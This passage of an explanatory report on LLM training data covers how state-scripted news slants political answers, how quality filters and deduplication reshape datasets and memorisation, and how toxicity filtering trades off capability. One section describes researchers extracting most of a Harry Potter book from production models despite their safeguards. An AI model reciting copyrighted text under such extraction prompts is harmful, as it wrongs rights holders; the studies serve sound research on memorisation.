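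They then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained little Chinese, on up to 64,000 documents. One version was trained on news scripted by the government, another on other state-controlled news on the same topics and from the same dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then went through the same post-training in English.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When the team asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

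The effect therefore survived post-training, at least in this model. Its size may differ in commercial models, whose training data mixes such articles with trillions of other words. Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the effect in GPT-3.5 by asking it the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translating the answers so that annotators could compare them in one language. The annotators judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for questions that were not about China. Larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed the same pattern when a language model judged the answers.

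The team also compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press is less free, models tended to portray the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

Government rules for AI companies could also produce a national slant. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes rules that require Chinese developers to restrict politically sensitive content. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's home region affects both its training data and its moderation policies, which makes their effects hard to separate. Waight and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking one American model the same question in two languages. But their comparison cannot rule out that post-training differs between languages, or that ordinary Chinese writers are also more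 favourable to their government.

### Languages with little text

Many models are trained on little text in any language but English. According to figures that Longpre and colleagues compiled, text in other languages made up 4 per cent of the training data for the first Llama model, 7 per cent for GPT-3 and 22 per cent for Google's PaLM. The share was 71 per cent for BLOOM, which an international group built to be multilingual.

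When a language has few web pages, a single publisher can supply a large part of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media accounts for up to 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. A developer who adds Uyghur pages to serve more people may also add a large amount of government news. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this. The developers wanted their model to represent languages more equally, but they blocked websites linked to Russian state media in every language and filtered their Russian text by topic.

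A model trained on little text in one language also relies on what it learned from text in other languages. In the Llama 2 experiment, scripted news in simplified Chinese affected answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent Korean. All three share some written characters, and therefore some tokens, with simplified Chinese.

The same dependence can be useful. Waight and colleagues also looked at vaccine schedules, which differ between countries, and found signs that public health agencies influence answers in the languages of their own countries. A parent who asks in a language spoken mainly in one country would usually want that country's schedule. If most of the text in that language were machine-translated from English, the model might learn to write the language fluently but give the American schedule, because the translations would not add local facts.

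Longpre and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that low-quality text dominates multilingual datasets, particularly in less common languages. Their experiments used only English, as did most of the others in this section, so there is much less evidence about how the choice of sources affects models in other languages.

### Code

Developers often include code partly because they expect it to improve reasoning in general, but the evidence supports this only for some tasks. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) compared models trained with different amounts of code. More code improved arithmetic, especially with longer numbers, but worsened results on tasks that depend on knowledge of language or of the world. Those results worsened even when the researchers added code without reducing the amount of ordinary text, so a shortage of ordinary text cannot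 be the whole explanation.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared 92 models. Models trained on more than about 20 to 25 per cent code did better on programming problems but worse on tests of common sense and language understanding. The team estimated that 15 to 25 per cent code gives a good balance. They then trained models of 460 million parameters on different mixes and found that the best share of code for language tasks alone was about 8 per cent, close to the share in the Olmo 3 mix.

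Removing code and mathematics from the Pile barely changed the scores in the *Guide*, which is unsurprising because its questions did not require programming. These tests mostly involve short answers from base models, so they provide little evidence on whether training on code helps a model work through a long problem step by step, a benefit many developers now want from code.

### What a list of sources would have predicted

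Liu and colleagues also used the 92 models to test how much documentation helps with prediction. For each of 12 benchmarks, they first predicted a model's score from its number of parameters and training tokens. They then added the documented mix of sources, details of the model's design and features of the text it generated. This reduced the average error by 3 to 28 per cent, depending on the benchmark.

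On a test of school mathematics problems, for example, guessing the median score gave an average error of 15.7 points. Knowing the model's size and amount of data reduced the error to 6.0 points, and adding the extra information reduced it to 5.1. A list of sources alone would probably have helped less, because the extra information included percentages and details of the model's design.

The effects of age would have been fairly easy to predict from a list that dated each crawl, but not from one that only named Common Crawl. An outsider could also have guessed that removing biomedical papers would hurt answers to biomedical questions, although the same reasoning would have led to the wrong answer for academic papers.

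The outsider would have needed to know how much of the training data was code and how much was in less common languages. A list of sources that includes code does not show whether code makes up 5 per cent of the data or 40 per cent. The amount of data in each language is especially hard to find, because even the most open releases in Islam and Zaman's audit did not report it adequately.

An outsider could have guessed the direction of the political slant from any of the large English datasets, because they all lean the same way. Its strength in the finished assistant would have been much harder to guess without knowing about post-training.

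State media would have been the hardest to spot. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news website, so even a complete list of web addresses would not have revealed most of them. Waight and colleagues found them because they could search the text itself.

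## What does quality filtering change?

Two developers can both start from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and end up with very different training text because their quality filters keep different pages. One filter might keep pages that resemble encyclopedia articles, and the other pages that resemble helpful forum answers. A list of sources would not show this difference, because it would name Common Crawl for both developers.

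### How a quality classifier works

Developers train a quality classifier to distinguish reference texts they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, from a random sample of the pages they want to filter. The classifier gives each page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the page is to be a reference text. The developers then discard every page that scores below a chosen threshold, such as the score that only the top 10 per cent of pages reach.

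Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out what the score measures. For an ideal classifier, the score of a page x is:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x))

p_ref(x) is how common such a page is among the reference texts, and p_pool(x) is how common it is in the pool. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose pages like A make up 6 per cent of the reference texts and 3 per cent of the pool, while pages like B make up 4 per cent and 1 per cent. A scores 6/9, or 0.67, and B scores 4/5, or 0.80. B ranks higher, although A is more typical of the reference texts, because B is rarer in the pool.

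Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on text filtered, more or less strictly, for similarity to a reference set. With most reference sets, stricter filtering raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. Past a certain point, though, it usually made the models worse at predicting the reference texts. The researchers conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad text, and only partly by finding text like the reference. They advise against using a filter to pick out a tiny "golden" subset.

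### Quality depends on the reference

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 used Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit as examples of high-quality text. The classifier for FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public dataset, learned from a Llama model's ratings of how educational each page was. The classifier for DCLM-Baseline learned from instructions and Reddit explanations, much as the Olmo 3 classifier did.

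These definitions of quality overlap only partly. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares the FineWeb-Edu classifier with one based on DCLM's on the same release of Common Crawl. Only 368 web domains were in the top 1,000 for both classifiers.

The choice also affects what a model is good at. In *SmolLM2* (2025), researchers trained one model on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and another on the same amount of DCLM. The first did better on tests of academic knowledge, and the second on tests of common sense. The team eventually used a mix of 60 per cent FineWeb-Edu and 40 per cent DCLM.

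Some of these differences come from subject matter. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the educational classifier increased the share of pages about teaching, history and politics, and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment and travel. Style also affects the score. In a test described in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), researchers rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia, and the average score rose in all 26 subject areas even though the pages' subject matter stayed the same.

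A developer can limit the effect on subject matter by comparing each page only with others on the same topic, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. A page about property law then competes with other legal pages rather than with science lessons. This method does not correct for low scores caused by a page's style.

### Whose writing the filters remove

A small difference in how often pages pass a filter can greatly change who is represented in the data. In this invented example, one group writes 10 per cent of the pages in a pool:

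| | Pages in the pool | Share that pass | Pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 3% | 2,700 |

The filter removes 99 per cent of the group's pages and 97 per cent of everyone else's. Although these rates are close, the group's share of the data falls from 10 per cent to about 3.6 per cent.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They then compared each school's average score with census data about its area.

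Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With other factors held constant, schools in fully urban counties scored 6.9 percentage points higher than those in fully rural ones. Scores also rose by 1 point with each doubling of local house prices, and with each 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. By these estimates, a school in an urban county where 60 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000 would score about 11 points higher than one in a rural county where 20 per cent have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

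Together, the school and area characteristics explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points. The study scored amateur writing about school life, so it does not show how many pages by rural authors the real filter removed.

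Gururangan and colleagues then compared the scores with other measures of quality. They found no significant difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than both prize-winning non-fiction and a collection of amateur fiction.

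A later study, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), covered far more of the web. It collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used software to extract the creators' interests, occupations and locations. It then ran ten filters on another page from each site, six for quality and four for identifying English.

The table gives results for four quality classifiers that differed only in their reference texts. On average, 10 per cent of pages fall in each of the top and bottom tenths of scores, so 43 per cent is more than four times the average.

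| Reference texts | Occupation or role with most pages in the top tenth | Occupation or role with most pages in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondent (38%) | Home inspector (33%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developer (43%) | Home inspector (31%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondent (32%) | Quilter (25%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureate (35%) | Wedding planner (21%) |

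Most of this follows from the topics the reference texts cover. Reddit users share many links about software and few about home inspections. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored lower, though the relationship was weak.

Nearly every filter removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even within the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to score better because they can afford editors. Also unexpectedly, they found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores. Location mattered most for the language filters. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from a site associated with Eastern Asia as one from a site associated with Northern Europe, partly because many of the Asian sites mixed English with another language.

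*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak and that has its own grammatical rules. Of 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, 13 gave African American Language lower scores than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia in their reference texts, so a formal reference does not always produce the expected bias against African American Language.

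The team also counted documents that a classifier identified as African American Language in 12 public datasets. These documents made up about 0.03 per cent of FineWeb but only 0.0009 per cent of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passed the educational classifier. That filter seems to have cut their share about thirtyfold. The counts are rough, because annotators who speak the language found its features in fewer than half of the identified texts they checked. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

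Filters for harmful text can have similar effects. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found that several of these filters disproportionately flag sentences mentioning transgender people.

### Removing topics from Russian text

The Latvian company Tilde deliberately removed certain topics from the Russian training data for its 30-billion-parameter model, which covers 34 European languages. According to the paper *TildeOpen LLM*, blocking websites linked to Russian state media still left strong anti-Western sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text. The developers therefore sorted the Russian documents statistically into 200 clusters by vocabulary and removed the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which made up about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

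The developers had good reason to act, given how much state media can affect a model's answers. But a cluster defined by its vocabulary contains both sides of an argument. Removing a cluster about war would discard an article by a Russian opponent of the invasion of Ukraine along with the propaganda, and removing one about LGBT topics would discard advice for gay teenagers along with attacks on them. The model may have learned about these subjects from text in other languages, but the benchmarks for the base model test grammar, reading and general knowledge, so they would not measure how it discusses these subjects in Russian.

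Outsiders know about this choice only because the developers described it in a few sentences. They could not have inferred it from the list of source datasets or the total of 77.5 billion Russian tokens. Without the description, someone who noticed that the model wrote oddly about the war would have had little reason to suspect a filter.

Outsiders can also use a developer's description to test a filter on text they choose, as Gururangan and colleagues did with GPT-3's filter. Lucy and colleagues could include only filters that developers had described in enough detail, and they note that many descriptions are too vague for others to reproduce the filter.

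### Training on unfiltered text

If filters remove some people's writing more than others', one option is to stop filtering. Mohri and colleagues tested whether that would make models worse. They started with the 670-million-token sample on which they had measured how much five standard filters remove, and compared the unfiltered sample with each of the five filtered versions. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters and looked for the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach on each dataset with any amount of training.

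Loss was measured on two datasets of filtered web pages and one of synthetic text. If anything, this choice should favour the filters, because the test text resembles what filters keep.

A model with 15 million parameters trained on the unfiltered pool still did worse than those trained on four of the five filtered versions after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes through the pool. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered pool did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, which may have been too few for a fair test, so the team increased that version to 100 million tokens. Training on the full pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

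The team then deliberately added two kinds of junk to the pool, random strings of letters and extra web pages with their words in random order. Small models got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with shuffled pages added than with the pool alone, even when those pages amounted to several times the pool's size. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" together, so the model can learn that they are related. Random strings contain no such information, but they did less harm to larger models.

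Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle good and bad text in separate parts of its network, while a small one has to use the same parts for both. They proved a version of this for a much simpler linear model but did not check whether it happens inside the language models.

False statements could do more harm than junk, because they look like ordinary text. The paper includes a simple model in which the probability of an answer equals its share of the relevant training text. The reduction in loss from filtering is then:

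reduction = −ln(P + (1 − P) · r)

Suppose 90% of the relevant text gives the correct answer before filtering. If the filter keeps incorrect text half as often as correct text, the loss falls by 0.05. If it keeps incorrect text twice as often, the loss rises by 0.10. If it keeps both equally often, the loss stays the same. GPT-3's filter may be close to that last case for news, since it gave reliable and unreliable outlets similar scores.

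To see how common false statements are, the team searched Common Crawl for documents related to test questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The gaps were similar or larger for world religions, biology and medical genetics. These questions cover textbook facts, and the balance could be very different for a disputed political claim or a popular health myth.

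### How much computing it would take

The larger the pool of text, the more training it takes before unfiltered text produces a better model than filtered text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the full pool gave better results than the version filtered with RefinedWeb-style rules after about one pass when the full pool held 670 million tokens, three passes when it held 2 billion and ten when it held 10 billion.

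From such results, Mohri and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take for training on all 240 trillion tokens in their source pool to beat training on the filtered version. They fitted the trend in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the pool. Both gave about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ used in the largest training runs, by the estimate they cite.

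The two fits give similar estimates of the computing needed but imply very different model sizes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 10³⁰ operations could train a model of about 17 trillion parameters on about 40 passes through the pool, or one of about 170 trillion on four passes. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. The estimate extrapolates from pools of 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger, and it covers only the rule-based filters, not quality classifiers.

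Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that a developer whose budget covers training on only a small part of the web still has good reason to filter. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on the next-best dataset needed about 300 billion tokens to match that score.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied more of the cases between these extremes. They prepared 23 versions of Common Crawl text, 14 by filtering or deduplicating it and nine with synthetic text. They trained over 2,000 models on them, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. For each version, they fitted an equation that predicts the loss from the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

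loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters describe how quickly the loss falls as the model and the dataset grow. The filters changed all of these values, often improving one while worsening another, so the best filter for a small training run can be worse than others for a large one.

Suppose the last term is 100/D^0.15 with strict filtering and 400/D^0.2 with loose filtering, and everything else is equal. At 1 billion tokens, the term is 4.5 with strict filtering and 6.3 with loose. The two are equal at about 1.1 trillion tokens, and at 100 trillion loose filtering has the lower term, 0.63 against 0.79. These numbers are invented, but Ardalani and colleagues found many such crossings in their fitted curves.

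Their results support the idea that the best filter depends on the amount of computing used, but they do not show that using no filter eventually works best. None of their 14 filtered versions used a quality classifier like the ones above. They also found that the ranking of filters varied considerably with the kind of text used for testing, from emails to legal opinions. They recommend testing a filter at or near the scale of the planned model, because small experiments can mislead. The same caution applies to developers who choose a filter using small models and to the forecast that 10³⁰ operations would make filters unnecessary.

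Both studies judged datasets mainly by loss, and Mohri and colleagues added three benchmarks of science questions and common sense. Neither study tested the models for bias or looked at how they behave after post-training. Gururangan, Lucy, Deas and their colleagues audited what filters do to text, but did not train models on the results. It therefore remains unclear whether a model trained on unfiltered text would understand African American Language better, or know more about home inspections.

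Training without filters would also bring back abusive text, though perhaps less than expected. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that quality filters leave most toxic content in the data.

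## What does deduplication change?

Deduplication reduces how many times a model trains on the same text. Unlike quality filters, which score each page on its own, it compares pages with one another. Developers deduplicate partly to save computation and partly because models can often reproduce repeated text word for word.

### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

Software finds exact duplicates by computing a hash of each document, a short number derived from its text, and looking for matches. Near-duplicates share most of their words, like a repost of the hobbyist's bicycle page under a new header. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found many in C4 that a computer had generated from a template, such as flight adverts that differ only in the cities and dates. Semantic duplicates have the same meaning but different wording,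 like two independent guides to the same repair. Developers can find these by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a model computes to represent a text's meaning (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, *Mosaic Memory*, 2024).

Developers also choose what unit of text to compare. Two pages on different subjects can share a long cookie notice, which a comparison of whole documents would miss. Lee and colleagues therefore also looked for any string of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, and deleted the repeats. This removed 7.2 per cent of the tokens in C4, even though its developers had already deduplicated it. One 61-word sentence of promotional text about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in the dataset.

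### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

Near-duplicates have different hashes, so developers can't find them by matching hashes. Most use MinHash, a method that Andrei Broder published in 1997, which avoids comparing every pair of documents. The Olmo 3 team had nearly 13 billion web documents left after removing exact copies, which makes about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs.

The software first breaks each document into overlapping runs of words, often five words long. The Jaccard similarity of two documents, s, is the number of distinct runs that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the bicycle page and a repost each have 1,000 distinct runs and share 900 of them. Together they have 1,100 distinct runs, so s is 900/1,100, or about 0.82. Each changed word affects up to five runs, so about 20 scattered changes in a 1,000-word page are enough to reduce s this far.

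Next, a hash function gives every run an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to belong to any of their runs, and the documents share it only if that run is in both, so the chance that their smallest numbers match is s. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers.

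The software then divides the signature into b bands of r numbers and flags two documents if all the numbers in at least one band match. A given band matches with probability s^r, so all b bands fail to match with probability (1 − s^r)^b, and:

chance of being flagged = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 numbers, two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have a 33 per cent chance of matching in any one band and a 99.96 per cent chance of matching in at least one, which is enough to flag them. The chance of being flagged falls to 47 per cent at a similarity of 0.5 and to 5 per cent at 0.3. The software does not have to compare every pair, because it can group documents that share a band.

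Some of the flagged pairs are not very similar, so Ettinger and colleagues calculated the exact Jaccard similarity before removing anything. The FineWeb team instead treated every flagged pair as duplicates. If A matched B and B matched C, they put all three in one group and kept only one.

### How repetition affects memorisation

To measure the effect on memorisation, Lee and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters: one on ordinary C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents and one on C4 without repeated 50-token strings. Each model then wrote 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass through the training data, 1.9 per cent of the tokens generated by the first model were in strings of at least 50 tokens copied from its training text. The figures for the second and third models were 0.19 and 0.14 per cent respectively. Deduplication did not make the models worse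 at predicting new text.

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that when a string appeared ten times in the training data, models produced it about 1,000 times as often as a string that appeared once.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a more demanding test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave models a passage from the training data and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, a 6-billion-parameter model did so 33 per cent of the time after a 50-token prompt and 65 per cent after a 450-token prompt. Someone without the training text to use as prompts would therefore miss much of what a model has memorised. Larger models also memorised more.

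Deduplication reduced this kind of memorisation from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent for text that originally appeared fewer than 35 times. It did not help with text that appeared more than about 100 times, perhaps because the software missed some copies. All three papers tested the models that Lee and colleagues trained, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repetition by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into training data between 0 and 256 times, choosing the number at random for each text. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on how common a text was relative to the whole dataset, so models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies was spread through more data. Models could also forget text that appeared only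 early in training. The team recommends putting sensitive text early. This suggests that personal information is a greater risk in midtraining data, which comes last.

Deduplication protects privacy most for details that appear on many pages. It still leaves one copy of a phone number, and Lee and colleagues warn that passwords and medical records should not be in training data at all. Deleting repeated strings may also remove an author's credit but leave the text, if many pages credit the author in the same words.

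### Reproducing whole books

Recent studies have tested whether models can reproduce much longer texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent for each correct token.

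Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, and could reproduce nearly all of the Harry Potter book from its first few words. This would not be visible in an average across a dataset, although copyright suits are usually about particular works.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, found that commercial models can do the same despite their safeguards. Counting only long passages that matched almost word for word, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. But most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent or less, even though they mainly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised. A model that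 reproduces little of a book in such a test may still have memorised it, because *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that some models reproduced up to 60 per cent of books after fine-tuning on other books.

Deduplication can remove extra copies of a whole novel, but passages from a famous one also appear in reviews, fan sites and lists of quotations. A method that compares whole documents would keep these. The repeated passages may explain why models memorise famous books so well, but outsiders cannot check because the developers have not published their training data.

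### Near-copies that survive

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much such partial copies contribute to memorisation. The researchers added artificial sequences of 100 tokens, along with altered copies, to the training text of four small models, then tested how easily they could tell that a model had seen the original. A copy with 10 tokens replaced contributed at least 0.6 times as much as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

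It made little difference whether the replacement words preserved the meaning. Models seem to memorise a passage mainly from shared wording, so removing semantic duplicates would probably do little to prevent word-for-word copying.

Many of these near-copies survive deduplication. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public dataset whose developers had removed near-duplicate documents across all of its sources. Sequences with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies that differed in about 10 per cent of their tokens. If each of these counts for 0.6 of an exact copy, together they are equivalent to 1,800 exact copies.

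Many of these sequences presumably appear in documents that are otherwise different, but MinHash can miss them even when the whole document is a near-copy. If someone replaces one word in ten at random, only about 59 per cent of the five-word runs stay the same, and the Jaccard similarity falls to about 0.42. Developers typically aim to remove documents only when the similarity is at least 0.75 or 0.8.

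Duplication also affects test scores. Lee and colleagues found that 14.4 per cent of the test articles in RealNews, a news dataset, had near-copies in the training data. On a different set of news sentences, Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 10.1 for sentences with near-copies in its training data and 23.6 for those without (perplexity measures prediction error). Developers often remove test questions from training data by searching for exact matches, which can miss slightly altered versions.

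### Training models not to recite

Developers can also change the training itself. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from Swiss universities trained with a method called Goldfish, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model isn't trained to predict them. The preceding tokens determine which ones are left out, so the gaps fall in the same places in every exact copy of a passage. When the model later generates the passage, it has to predict the missing token at each gap without having been trained on it, and a wrong prediction usually leads it away from the original.

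The team reports that this largely prevented a 70-billion-parameter model from reciting text word for word, even text it had seen 128 times, while preserving its performance on other tasks. *Democratizing AI* (2025) found that the method reduced exact recall to about the level for text the model had not been trained on. Recall still rose slightly in a 405-billion-parameter model, probably because it had already memorised the missing tokens during its original pretraining.

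Near-copies could weaken this method too. Changing a word changes which later tokens the method leaves out, so a model trained on several versions of a passage might learn from one version the tokens left out of another.

### Why removing more can make a model worse

Removing more duplicates does not always produce a better model, although the evidence so far favours deduplication. The FineWeb team first deduplicated across 96 releases of Common Crawl, starting with the newest and removing any document that resembled one they had already kept. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that this cut about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but models trained on the result did little better than models trained on the text before deduplication. When the team deduplicated each release separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens and got a much better model.

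To find out why, they looked at a 2013 release from which the first method had removed about 90 per cent of the text. They trained one model on the text it had kept and another on the text it had removed, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The second model did better. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in later releases, so removing them from the 2013 release left text with more adverts, keyword lists and bad formatting.

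Deduplicating each release separately leaves more repeated text than global deduplication. If the bicycle page stayed online unchanged across all 96 releases, global deduplication would keep one copy, while separate deduplication could keep 96. The FineWeb team chose between the two methods using benchmark scores, which do not measure memorisation.

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Fang, Pouransari and colleagues measured the value of widely copied documents separately from the value of the copies. They selected 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline in different ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection.

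| How the team selected documents | Average score on 22 tests |
|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole groups of duplicates together | 34.1 |
| Remove duplicates from the whole dataset, then sample at random | 41.7 |
| Sample at random without removing duplicates first | 44.4 |
| Keep one copy of each document with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 |

Random sampling kept few duplicates but favoured documents with many copies, which were often better documents. The first method kept the duplicates and did worst. Copy counts were therefore useful for choosing documents, even though training on the copies was harmful. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a related method for other languages. The method removes duplicates across all releases but records how many each document had, then uses those counts to decide which documents to repeat.

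Strict filtering and deduplication eventually leave a developer with too little text, so the model has to train on the same text several times. Fang and colleagues compared ten passes through DCLM-Baseline with one pass through the dataset, ten times larger, that a quality classifier had filtered to produce it. Ten passes gave better results, but only after the team increased weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and helps keep a model from fitting its training text too closely. In a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling weight decay raised the score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. A single pass through ten times as much equally filtered text would have scored higher still, at 0.550.

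This seems to conflict with Mohri and colleagues' finding that unfiltered text eventually gives better results, but they allowed many passes through the larger pool, while Fang and colleagues allowed one. Fang and colleagues expect that a developer with plenty of computing power but little text would do better to repeat the larger dataset a few times than the smaller one many times.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that doubling the number of passes over the training data roughly tripled how often a small model reproduced text from it. If that trend continued, ten passes would lead the model to reproduce training text nearly forty times as often as one pass, and deduplicating the text beforehand would not prevent this.

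### Judging a claim that data "was deduplicated"

A developer who writes only that its data "was deduplicated" could mean any of these procedures. Readers first need to know how similar two texts had to be to count as duplicates. The threshold alone is not enough, because the chance that a pair is flagged also depends on the bands. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026), the developers' paper on a small German model, reports a threshold of 0.8 and 9 bands of 13 numbers. For these settings and two others, the formula gives very different chances of flagging a pair.

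| Settings | Flagged at s = 0.5 | Flagged at s = 0.8 | Flagged at s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: 450 bands of 20 | 0.04% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| *The FineWeb Datasets*: 14 bands of 8 | 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Gold and colleagues: 9 bands of 13 | 0.1% | 40% | 93% |

The German settings would miss most pairs exactly at the stated threshold. Readers can work this out only because the team published both numbers. Even published settings can be confusing. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports 20 bands of 450 numbers, which would flag only about 20 per cent of pairs with a similarity of 0.99. This is probably a mistake for 450 bands of 20, the settings that Lee and colleagues used.

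The results also depend on the unit being deduplicated, since removing duplicate documents leaves repeated paragraphs in place, and on how much of the data is compared at once. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) explains that developers most often deduplicate each source separately, which would leave a Wikipedia article in the data twice if Common Crawl also contained a copy. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies from their whole web collection but divided it into 32 parts before looking for near-copies, so reposts of the bicycle page could survive if they were in different parts.

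Finally, readers need to know how often the developer repeated documents afterwards, as the Olmo 3 team did with its highest-scoring pages.

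## Does removing toxic or dangerous text make a model safer?

Developers remove some text, such as insults and slurs, so that a model will not imitate it, and other text, such as details of dangerous laboratory work, so that a model will not learn the facts in it. There is much stronger evidence that filtering limits what a model knows than that it changes how the model tends to behave.

### The cost of filtering for toxicity

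Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1 for features such as profanity, insults and threats. They chose several score thresholds and, for each one, removed the documents above it and trained a model on the rest. The table compares these models with one trained on all of C4.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output | Ability to recognise toxicity | Question-answering score |
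|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output. It also made the model worse at answering ordinary questions and at recognising toxic text, which matters to a company that wants to use the model for moderation. Perspective was used both to filter the training data and to score the models' output, so the drop in toxicity was measured only by the filter's own standard.

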